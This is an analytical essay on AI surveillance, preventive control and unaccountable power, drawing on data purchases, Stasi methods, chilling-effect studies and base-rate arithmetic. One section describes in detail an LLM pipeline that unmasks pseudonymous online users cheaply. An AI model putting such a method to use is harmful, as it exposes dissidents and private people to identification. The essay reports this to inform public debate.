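# AI surveillance, preventive control and the concentration of power: the arguments for and against acting before harm occurs

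## What surveillance, prevention and unaccountable power mean, and what AI changes

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to gather and analyse information about people so that someone, usually a government, can influence or control what they do. States watched their populations long before computers, using informers, opened letters and card indexes, but the number of staff they could pay roughly limited how many people they could watch. Software that reads text, recognises faces and searches video loosens that limit. With such software, the older hope of finding dangerous people and stopping them before they hurt anyone also looks practical.

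In the United States that hope is official policy. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) describes the core challenge as ensuring that American agencies can "detect, analyze, and disrupt threats before they reach our shores or borders". Some argue that technology will enable individuals to kill on a mass scale, and that only early detection could then protect everyone else. Others reply that a government able to find and stop every would-be killer could find and stop every opponent just as easily, and that nobody could then vote it out or overthrow it. Both sides rely on a few key terms, but they don't always mean the same things by them.

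### The terms

Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people in order to influence or control what they do. It starts with a population or a place and may later identify suspects, whereas a detective investigating a burglary starts with a crime, collects information relevant to it and closes the file when the case ends. Some police work is both surveillance and investigation, such as tapping a gang's phones for a year. A useful test is whether the watching began before anyone had a reason to suspect the particular person.

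This definition applies no matter how the watcher got the information, unlike the American government's usage. In 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to drop contract terms that barred it from using Claude, a language model (a program trained on text that can read, write and answer questions) made by the company Anthropic, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it, and Anthropic sued. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's technology chief considered such terms unnecessary because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon's usage of "surveillance" excludes the records of movements and browsing that it buys from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal data. Disagreement over those records seems to have blocked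 a deal. According to a New York Times story summarised by the privacy group EPIC, officials wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans.

OpenAI, another AI company, accepted a contract that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through purchased data. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press objects that the word "deliberate" could make the clause ineffective, because agencies generally treat Americans' data in a bulk purchase as acquired incidentally. This objection is weaker if surveillance is defined by how data is used, because analysts who search the data for people to act on are then conducting surveillance, whatever the agency meant to buy.

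Preventive control means restricting, detaining or deterring people because of what someone predicts they will do, not because of what they have done. A prison sentence for robbery punishes a past act, even though it also keeps the robber off the street. Keeping him locked up after his sentence ends because an official expects him to rob again is preventive control. Conspiracy laws fall in between, because they punish an agreement that people have already made, but do so because of the harm that might follow.

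In general use, pre-emptive action means any action taken to stop a harm before it occurs, including measures that single nobody out, such as a lock on a laboratory freezer. Writers on the ethics of war use "pre-emptive" more narrowly, for action against an imminent attack, and call action against a threat expected later "preventive".

Unaccountable power is power whose holder need not explain its use, cannot be punished for abusing it and cannot be removed by those subject to it. This doesn't depend on how much power the holder has. A president who commands a nuclear arsenal but leaves office after losing an election is accountable to voters, while a prison guard whom no inmate can report answers to nobody. Power can also be accountable in one of these ways but not another. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026) surveyed people who oversee intelligence agencies in eleven democracies.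 All but one delegation said that nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for commercial data, and none had binding power to delay or block one. Voters in those countries can still remove the government, but overseers can hardly demand an explanation for a contract they don't know about.

### Three test cases

An airport scanner examines everyone, suspected or not, to stop people carrying weapons aboard. It only just fits the definition of surveillance, because it captures a single moment and leaves nothing to analyse if the airport deletes the image. Staff who take a knife from a passenger act pre-emptively, but "preventive control" describes this poorly because they act on what they can see the passenger carrying, not on a forecast of what the passenger will do. Running a scanner also doesn't give anyone much power, unless the airport starts keeping the images and joining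 them to travel records.

A watch list of people whom officials expect to turn violent puts a listed person under preventive control if it stops them from boarding a plane, perhaps without their ever having faced a court. Keeping the list involves no surveillance in itself, because agencies gathered the information earlier. Accountability is also weak, since Just Security describes a place on such a list as nearly impossible to challenge. The people on it may therefore get no explanation, even in a country where they can vote out the government that maintains it.

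Suppose everyone had to wear a device that reported their location and conversations all day. This would be close to complete surveillance. Whether it was also preventive control would depend on who opened the recordings and when. If police could look only after a murder, to find out who was there, the device would help punish past acts. It would also deter people, but it would deter everyone alike and involve no forecast about anyone. If software scanned the recordings for signs of a planned crime and sent officers in response, that would be preventive control. Such a system need not be unaccountable, since it could, at least in principle, be run by officials whom voters can dismiss. Whether voters would keep that power for long is a question of fact, and much of the argument about preventive surveillance depends on the answer.

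### From collecting information to stopping people

During the Vietnam war, the US Army ran a programme called CONUS Intel that monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. According to Just Security, it had some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. The East German secret police watched its population much more closely, which required an enormous staff. This kind of work involves collecting information, linking records that concern the same person, identifying that person, interpreting speech and images, predicting what people will do, and intervening. AI has greatly reduced the cost of some of these stages but has barely changed the others.

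Collection became cheap mostly because of phones and advertising. An app may offer its advertising space in an instant automated auction, and the bidders receive data about the user, which can include location. Interface points out that registering as a bidder is easy enough for an intelligence agency to do through a shell company. Agencies can also buy data from brokers. German journalists showed how easily anyone can buy 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people. Just Security recounts reports that the US military has bought location data harvested from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* also lists medical bills, insurance claims and airline passenger records among the data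 federal agents can buy.

American courts have restricted the government's power to demand location data but not its power to buy it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history, and in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the reasoning to short periods. Agencies maintain that the warrant rule doesn't cover data they buy. The FBI's director testified in 2023 that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from advertising. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the bureau was telling the Senate that it does buy location data. Bang and Gallagher, reporting for Bloomberg, note that purchases can yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists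 and criminals. Outsiders have trouble judging how often they do. The office that coordinates US intelligence published its first report on the subject in September 2026, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, complains that federal law enforcement has not yet done even that much.

Number-plate cameras, like phone apps, collect records of where people go. Flock Safety, one of several American suppliers, operates about 120,000 of them, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Each camera photographs passing vehicles and logs the plate, time and place, whether or not anyone suspects the driver. *The Unblinking Network*, a personal newsletter by Hinds, gives an estimate of 20 billion vehicles scanned a month by a network of just over 80,000 readers. That is roughly 8,000 a day per camera,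 which is believable for a busy road, but the figure deserves some caution. However, dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts, according to Laperruque's *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (2026), and Flock has cut its default storage period from 30 days to 7, according to EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026).

Linking records used to depend on shared identifiers. A program could join entries from two databases if both contained the same phone number, for example, but otherwise an analyst had to read both and spot the connection. Analysts also had to sort material into fields, such as name and number, before the program could start. FALCON-SA, a tool that the contractor Palantir supplied to the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, links government and commercial databases to show connections between people and organisations. Language models can extract facts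 directly from unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, so fewer people can process more material. Companies and agencies are also combining their data sources. The ACLU of Maine describes Flock linking its licence-plate records to data brokers' files, and The Intercept (2025) reported on a plan for US intelligence agencies, which had already bought more commercial data than they could organise, to buy it through a single portal.

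Secrecy makes it harder to link all the data. Intelligence agencies show each analyst only the secrets their work requires. According to Fortune (2026), if an agency trained a model on all its files, an outsider with the right prompts might be able to extract the contents of any file.

The best measurements of what AI changes concern identification. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had posted links to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts, software removed names, handles and links, and a model with web search then tried to identify the user. It named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes,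 where a human investigator might need hours. At that price, trying to name 100,000 accounts, one for each person in the Army's files, would cost between $100,000 and $400,000. The comparison is loose, because Army agents also infiltrated groups and learned things that nobody had posted anywhere.

For larger tests the researchers built a system that works in stages. It begins with 987 LinkedIn profiles and hunts for their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

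- One model extracts biographical details from the posts.
- Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and keeps the 100 nearest candidates.
- Another model picks the likeliest candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
- A confidence score decides whether the system reports the match or stays silent.

When the researchers set the threshold so that 99 per cent of reported matches were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employer, school and city, found 0.1 per cent. Accounts were harder to find in a larger pool of users, but by less than one might expect. With 90 per cent of reported matches right, the system found 68.3 per cent of accounts in a pool of 1,000 users and 55.2 per cent in a pool of 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it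 would find about 45 per cent in a pool of a million.

These figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. People who link a LinkedIn page to an account cannot have cared much about anonymity, and everyone in these matching tests had an account in the pool, which a real investigator could not assume. The success rate also depends heavily on how much a person has written. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across different film forums, they identified 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The test closest to real conditions used partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released. The model tried to identify 33 of the scientists and, as far as the researchers could judge, named nine correctly and two wrongly. That rate is lower than the figures above,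 but the interviewer had tried to protect these scientists' identities.

Most collected material used to go to waste at the interpretation stage. Ball (2026) observes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that London is full of cameras whose recordings nobody watches. Ball also recalls that after Edward Snowden exposed mass data collection by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, Congress asked the agency for successes. It could show only that its system had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. A specialist quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) says that the limit used to be collection and is now analysis.

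AI is eroding that limit. Police can search Flock's footage in ordinary words. They have done so at least hundreds of times to find people rather than cars, using descriptions such as "person on skateboard", according to data from the news site 404 Media cited in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026). Some of the searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. This is function creep, the use of a surveillance system for purposes other than the one that justified building it. Text is just as vulnerable, because models can infer a writer's politics from posts that never state them. An analyst could therefore search a whole dataset for people who hold a certain opinion.

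Intelligence agencies reveal less about such uses than police forces do. Section 702 is the American law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and they collect Americans' messages in the process. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* judges it likely that agencies have used AI tools in this work for some years, and Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models weaken the rules meant to protect Americans. The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, but ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* explains that surveillance already authorised continues until March 2027. Anthropic's objections did not extend this far. According to a news report quoted by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, the company was willing to let the NSA use its technology on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance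 Act, which contains Section 702.

British practice is even harder to observe. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to gauge sentiment, map relationships and predict movements, but the group had to infer this from leaks, tenders and speeches. The heads of MI6 and the CIA did say publicly in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information in large amounts of data, and in 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years. An official review of Britain's surveillance law, quoted by Interface, found that the agencies were training models on bulk datasets to build tools, without looking up the individuals in them. This practice is hard to classify under any definition of surveillance, because the agencies hold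 data on many people but have not yet singled anyone out.

Of the changes AI brings to surveillance, prediction is the least documented. Officials have always guessed who might turn violent, but a model can cheaply produce a guess about everyone in a database. *Mass Surveillance for Profit* (Schwartzberg, 2025) reports that Flock's AI flags vehicle movements to police as suspicious. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes ELITE, an app Palantir made for ICE that maps possible deportation targets and gives each a dossier and a "confidence score". The score rates how sure the system is of the person's current address, which officers can check by visiting, and does not predict whether the person will commit a crime. Cheap predictions are also not necessarily accurate. In a study cited by Just Security, five language models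 overestimated the chance that their answers were right by between 20 and 60 per cent. The rarer the harm being predicted, the larger the share of flagged people who will be harmless.

The last step in the chain is for someone to act on the analysis. Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, writes that automation has freed the government from the limit set by the number of people it employs. That is roughly true of surveillance, but arrests still require officers, vehicles and cells. Many other interventions are administrative. Once the analysis is done, an official can cancel a visa, refuse a benefit or add a name to a watch list with little extra work. In early 2025 the US government reportedly began using AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students under a scheme nicknamed "catch and revoke". This last step is also when earlier mistakes affect people. Reason Foundation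 mentions a driver who was held at gunpoint because a camera had misread her number plate.

### What is documented and what is imagined

Ball opens with a near-future scene in which residents of an American city organise against immigration raids. Federal agents use purchased data to identify the organisers, hundreds of AI-run false personas join their group chats, and face recognition raises an alert when certain people cross a police line. Ball calls the scene hypothetical but says that all the technology in it already exists and is widely used.

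Some parts of the scene are better supported than others. Government purchases of personal data are well documented. Cushing's *locate x* summarises a leaked account of ICE's capabilities that includes phone location, face recognition and tools for approaching people undercover online. Ball invented the army of AI personas and the single system that joins everything together in real time. Building such a system may be only a matter of money and policy, as Ball says, but agencies that had trouble keeping their purchased data in order are some distance from running one. The journalist Sam Biddle makes a more modest claim in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), that abilities people used to associate with the NSA or the CIA are now for sale, including to a contractor in Virginia. If so, the power to watch people may spread widely as well as become concentrated.

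An officer looking for a bomb-maker and an official looking for the organisers of a protest could use the same purchased data and the same plain-language search, and the overseers whom Interface surveyed would often not know that either had the data. This raises the question of whether anyone can have the capacity to stop harms in advance without also gaining power that nobody else can check.

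## How being watched changes behaviour: theories and evidence

Surveillance can affect people whom no official ever arrests, questions or even looks at. Someone who suspects that an agency reads private messages may decide not to send one. Giving up lawful speech or action for fear of being watched is called a chilling effect. Theorists disagree about whether the watcher must really be able to see much to control people, or whether people only need to believe it can. If belief is enough, a government could control people by announcing an all-seeing AI system years before it has one.

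### Theories of control

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, gave the classic account of how being watched changes behaviour in *Panopticon* (1791), a set of letters proposing a new kind of prison. The cells form a ring around a central lodge, and windows in the outer wall light each prisoner from behind. Blinds hide the inspector, so the prisoners can't tell when he is looking. Bentham reasoned that they would therefore behave as though he were watching, which would let a single inspector control many people.

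Bentham wanted inspectors to spend as much time as possible actually watching, because the more likely inspection was, the more firmly prisoners would believe they were being watched. He imagined an inspector who secretly notes one prisoner's offences for a day and then reads out the list, so that the others conclude that he sees them too. Members of the public would be free to walk into the lodge and watch the inspector. The British government never built the prison.

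The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that the same arrangement had spread to schools, barracks, factories and hospitals. Bentham's prisoner behaves because he calculates that he might be punished if he doesn't. Foucault thought that people who know they are visible also begin to supervise themselves, compare themselves with the institution's idea of a normal pupil or soldier, and form habits to match. If Foucault is right, many prisoners should keep these habits after they learn that the lodge is empty, whereas Bentham's account implies that they should soon go back to their old ways.

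Gilles Deleuze, another French philosopher, thought that Foucault had described a world that was already ending, in which institutions such as schools and prisons work on people by enclosing them. In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), Deleuze argued that newer forms of control let people move about but check at each point whether to let them through. He used an example from his co-author Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open the doors of their home, street and district with an electronic card that may not work on a given day. This system works even if residents don't feel watched or acquire good habits, because a computer tracks where they are and can refuse their cards. China came close to this during the covid pandemic, when an app gave each user a green, yellow or red code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how a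 change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home.

The political scientist James C. Scott was more interested in how a state comes to know about its people. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) argues that officials can't administer a society too complex for them to understand, so they simplify it by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. These simplifications change the society as well as recording it. In Scott's opening example, German foresters who counted only timber replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species. The new trees grew well for one generation and badly in the next, because the old woods had contained much that the trees needed but the foresters hadn't counted. On this view, the state gains control by making people countable, largely regardless of whether they feel watched, but loses it where its categories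 miss something important.

Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, hold that surveillance can make people less free without changing what anyone does. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination rather than the absence of interference. A person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without being forced to take their interests into account. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Pettit considers the slave unfree because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill, and he has good reason to flatter the master. The historian Quentin Skinner has applied the idea to surveillance, arguing that an agency able to read people's email whenever it likes takes away some of their liberty even if it never opens a message.

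Critics think this sets the standard too high. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), points out that only the people acting together can restrain a government, and a people able to do that could also gang up on any one of its members. Perhaps nobody is ever wholly free from domination, but domination seems to come in degrees. An agency that needs a judge's permission to read a letter dominates the letter-writer less than one that doesn't.

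The US Supreme Court's view is much further from Pettit's. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the Army's surveillance of civilians, arguing that its mere existence chilled their speech. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, recounts that the Court dismissed the case because a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm. In 2013 the Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance for similar reasons. A republican would answer that being exposed to the power of surveillance is itself the specific harm.

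Two hypothetical cases show how these theories differ. Suppose a government puts up ten thousand dummy cameras and everyone believes they work. Bentham would expect people to behave until they found out the cameras were fake, while Foucault would expect some to go on behaving afterwards. The cameras would be useless for the kind of control Deleuze describes, since they can't recognise anyone or lock a door, and Scott's officials would learn nothing from them. Now suppose the cameras work but nobody knows they exist. People would not weigh the risk of being watched, as Bentham's prisoners do, or supervise themselves, as Foucault describes. Officials could still use the pictures to refuse people entry, build up files on them or ruin them, and Pettit would say that everyone had become less free without noticing.

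### Bluffing and feigned loyalty

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian governments already run a "panopticon bluff", something like the dummy-camera scheme. When officials and technology firms present AI as all-knowing, citizens censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but they think it is much worse at picking out dangerous people from millions of ordinary citizens, because any setting either flags too many harmless people or misses too many real opponents. Most citizens cannot tell which of these tasks a camera on their street can do.

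They give two main examples of how a bluff can fail. In 2022 officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them travelling to protest about a banking scandal. In Iran the government installed AI cameras to detect women breaking the compulsory dress code, but women kept appearing in public with their hair uncovered. The Iranian case fits the argument well, but the Chinese one is an odd choice because the red codes really could stop people from travelling. The episode showed that the system was arbitrary, which may have made people angrier, but it didn't show that the system was weak.

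The article also cites research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. That research studied whether people rely on an algorithm's forecasts. Fear of a police camera may work differently. A camera that often flags the wrong person could frighten people more than an accurate one, because behaving well would not protect them.

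Even when a ruler's bluff works, frightened citizens feign loyalty, and the ruler can no longer tell who means it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people express views they don't hold because they fear how others would react to their real ones, which he calls preference falsification.

An example in Kuran's earlier article *Now Out of Never* (1991) shows how badly a count of visible opponents can mislead a ruler. In a group of ten people, one openly opposes the government regardless of what others do. Two more would join once two people were protesting. The other seven need progressively larger crowds, starting with three people, then four, and so on, but the last will join only if everybody has. One protester isn't enough for anyone, so nine people keep pretending to support the government. Then one of the pair becomes slightly braver and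 joins the single protester. That makes two, which is enough for the other member of the pair, whose joining brings in the fourth person, and so on until nine of the ten are in open opposition. A ruler counting visible opponents the day before would have found only one, the same as in every previous year.

An agency that listens to private conversations can learn what people really think only if they don't suspect that anyone is listening. People who do suspect it will lie in private as well. A ruler who boasts about surveillance therefore gets more obedience but worse information. Officials make the information worse still. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have a strong incentive to hide bad news when their superiors judge them by how calm their district is, and that a risk score built on their reports will look just as precise as one built on the truth. Scott gives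 a similar warning about categories that no longer match the people in them.

Once rulers know who their opponents are, they also have to act against them. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Jie (Jason) Lian argues that rulers still depend on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey, according to the summary on the Journal of Democracy's page on Lian.

### Reading Wikipedia after Snowden

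In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the NSA. The disclosures changed what the public knew about the agency's ability to watch people while that ability stayed much the same, so they are a fairly good test of whether people's belief that they are being watched affects their behaviour.

Penney studied traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles. He chose articles that matched terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "Hamas", on a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them.

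A comparison of averages can't separate a sudden fall from a gradual decline that was already happening. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured both the jump between the lines and the change in slope. This showed an immediate fall in views of more than 30 per cent. But two extreme months distorted the trend. During the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, the article on Hamas received 928,533 and 1,220,490 views, against about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the immediate fall was 24 per cent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

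Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also fell that month, by about 15 per cent, so Penney compared several groups of articles:

| Articles | Estimated fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% (7% and not significant after a statistical correction) |
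| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% (not significant) |

Subtracting the general fall leaves a drop of 9 to 11 percentage points that might be due to fear of surveillance, much smaller than the headline figure of 30 per cent. Even this estimate is rough, because whatever reduced Wikipedia's traffic did not affect every subject equally. Articles on infrastructure, for example, hardly lost any readers in June.

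The articles on security agencies are a bigger problem. They were meant to resemble the terrorism articles without worrying readers, yet they lost 19 per cent of their views, which would leave only 7 percentage points for the chilling effect. Penney describes this fall as statistically insignificant, but the accompanying results give a p-value of 0.010, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a change about one time in a hundred. When Penney corrects for the similarity between each month's traffic and the previous month's, the fall shrinks to 7 per cent and is no longer statistically significant, while the fall for the terrorism articles remains at about 25 per cent. The evidence for a chilling effect is therefore decent, but it depends on that correction.

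Penney acknowledges other limits. There was no true control group, since the disclosures reached everyone at once. The data count page views, not people, and don't show which country readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The model also doesn't account for the time of year, and many students stop looking things up in June. But a summer lull wouldn't explain why views of the terrorism articles kept declining for another year.

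If readers did stay away, it probably wasn't because they expected to go to prison, as Penney knew of nobody who had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia. Penney also asked 415 people recruited online to rate the 48 topics from 1 to 5. They thought it unlikely that reading about the topics would get them into trouble with the government (1.95 on average), but more likely that they would avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62). The second average is still below the middle of the scale, though scores varied widely between topics. "Improvised explosive device" scored 3.46 and "Irish Republican Army" scored 2.24.

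Other research has found smaller effects or none. Marthews and Tucker's study of Google searches, a model for parts of Penney's design, found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after June 2013. In an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert, which Penney cites, the risk that embarrassing behaviour would become public online did not inhibit participants. Many studies have found that people who say they care about privacy go on giving away personal information. These results don't necessarily conflict with Penney's. An embarrassing post and a government file are different threats, and a reader loses very little by giving up one encyclopaedia article. Even a year after Snowden, readers looked up things they badly wanted to know about, such as Hamas during the fighting.

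### Informers in East Germany

The Wikipedia readers had only learned that surveillance existed, while East Germans lived with an agency that also acted on what it found. The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to the BStU, the German agency that took over its files. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives lower figures for the 1980s of about 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers, together about one East German in 75. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose them and generally turned volunteers away.

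Prisoners in Bentham's panopticon could see the lodge where the inspector sat, but East Germans could not tell who was watching them, since any colleague might be a Stasi informer. One writer quoted by Lichter and colleagues compared the Stasi's presence to a scratchy T-shirt, a constant irritation that people lived with.

Much of the Stasi's work was preventive control. BStU's *Die Methoden der Stasi*, a collection of documents for schools, explains that from the 1970s the agency turned increasingly from convicting offenders to preventing offences. East Germany wanted international recognition, and open brutality was bad for its reputation. A 1985 instruction told officers to spot hostile groups as they formed and stop them from becoming established. Officers were to keep watching former members after a group broke up, and to recruit informers among people including theology students, young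 artists and those interested in protecting the environment. Earlier, in 1966, the Stasi sent a soldier with the cover name "Thomas Baumann" to meet a woman who was planning to leave the country secretly, and she gave up the plan.

The Stasi called its quieter methods *Zersetzung*, which means decomposition or corrosion. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, an operation usually began with a tip about a possible breach of East German law. Officers made enquiries among the person's family, friends and colleagues, then drew up a plan. A 1976 directive, reprinted by BStU, recommends damaging people's reputations by mixing verifiable facts with believable lies that nobody could disprove. It also recommends arranging failures at work to destroy a person's self-confidence, and making the members of a group suspect one another. Suggested tools include anonymous letters,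 rumours and compromising photographs of real or staged meetings.

These methods didn't require victims to believe that anyone was watching them, and often worked better if they didn't, because people who blamed themselves or their friends for their bad luck wouldn't blame the state. In this respect the Stasi looks more like the network of secret working cameras than like Bentham's prison, and it needed all those staff. It also used people's beliefs. The same directive suggests pretending that one of the Stasi's own operations had been exposed, and the agency's general reputation intimidated people it had no plans to target.

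Lichter and colleagues tried to measure the long-run effects of Stasi surveillance on people. Comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual. The researchers instead made use of how East Germany was run. The central government in East Berlin made nearly all decisions, but the Stasi's district offices could choose how to watch their territory, so the number of informers could change at a district border where little else did. On average, operative informers (those who actively spied) made up 0.38 per cent of a county's population, ranging from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent.

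Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, using a survey that followed East Germans for two decades from June 1990. They assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Wall fell, even if they later moved. To exclude local differences between neighbouring counties, they predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part.

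They report effects for an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between 38 and 52 operative informers per 10,000 residents. With that many more informers:

- trust in strangers was lower by 0.10 of a standard deviation, in surveys taken in 2003 and 2008;
- the share of people intending to vote was 4.5 percentage points lower;
- interest in politics was lower by 0.26 of a standard deviation;
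- monthly income was about 84 euros lower, and people spent more time unemployed.

The effects on trust and politics appeared before the economic ones, as one would expect if distrust makes people poorer. In their 2021 journal version, Lichter and colleagues again report lasting damage to trust.

The design is clever, but a district border added little to the difference in informer density between neighbouring counties, which averaged 0.149 percentage points with a border between them and 0.121 without one. The researchers found that counties later watched more heavily had not differed significantly from the others in turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s, but with only 102 observations they could have missed moderate differences. If informers also spied across the border, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

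The data don't establish how the damage came about. Trust was still lower 18 years after the Stasi had gone, which fits Foucault's idea of lasting habits better than Bentham's calculating prisoner. But Foucault described institutions that make people orderly and useful, whereas these people had withdrawn from politics and earned less. Direct punishment is another possible explanation. The Stasi could keep its targets and their relatives out of university or have them dismissed, and Lichter and colleagues find that lower educational attainment accounts for much of the economic effect. A woman who lost her university place in 1985 would still have been earning less in 2005 even if she had never thought about surveillance. The number of informers in a county reflects both fear of the Stasi and the harm it did directly, and the study cannot separate the two.

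### Software in place of informers

Neither Penney nor Lichter and colleagues studied AI, and not all of their findings would apply to it. East Germans had reason to distrust their friends because a friend might be an informer. Replacing informers with cameras might do less damage to trust between people, even if the cameras watched more of them. False personas in group chats, of the kind Ball imagines, would again give people reason to distrust one another. The fear Penney measured seems more likely to carry over to AI, since news of surveillance was enough to cause it without human informers or arrests.

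The Iranian cameras are the closest example here to a test of AI surveillance, but their effect is hard to interpret. Reporters can see the women who go out with their hair uncovered, but not those who stayed at home or put on a scarf because of a camera. To count them, researchers would need records from before and after the cameras arrived, and from similar places without cameras.

Anastasopoulos and Lian want democrats to publicise the failures of AI surveillance so that people stop fearing it. This seems right where people fear more than the system can do. But Penney's results suggest that publicity about surveillance can itself scare people off. Underestimating surveillance is dangerous too. In tests by Lermen and colleagues, a language model cheaply identified people from their posts, and a dissident who writes under a pseudonym may not know this if they have heard that the state's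 surveillance is weaker than it claims.

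## Predicting who is dangerous: thresholds, rare events and false alarms

A government that can read everyone's messages still has to work out who is dangerous. Predictive systems usually give each person a score and flag everyone who scores above some threshold. How many of the flagged people are dangerous depends on how good the scores are, where officials set the threshold and, less obviously, how rare dangerous people are.

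### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is planning an attack. This is the base rate, the share of a population that has the property a system looks for. A city of a million people then contains 100 attackers and 999,900 harmless people. Suppose also that a surveillance system is 99 per cent accurate, meaning it flags 99 per cent of attackers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people (its false-positive rate). It will flag 99 attackers and 9,999 harmless people, so only about one alarm in 102 is real.

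The same steps give a general formula. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Threats whom the system flags make up b × s of the population, and harmless people whom it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Therefore:

share of flagged people who are threats = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When threats are very rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how the base rate, b, compares with the false-positive rate, f. In the example, raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would catch only one more attacker and leave all the false alarms in place. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. A single figure for "accuracy" doesn't mean much here either, because a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99 per cent of the city.

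The flagged people are still about 98 times as likely as the average resident to be attackers, so the flag is useful if the next step is cheap and harmless, such as a second test. The table shows what happens if the city runs another 99 per cent accurate test on everyone the first test flagged.

| Tests | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
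| Second test, independent of the first | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Second test that repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

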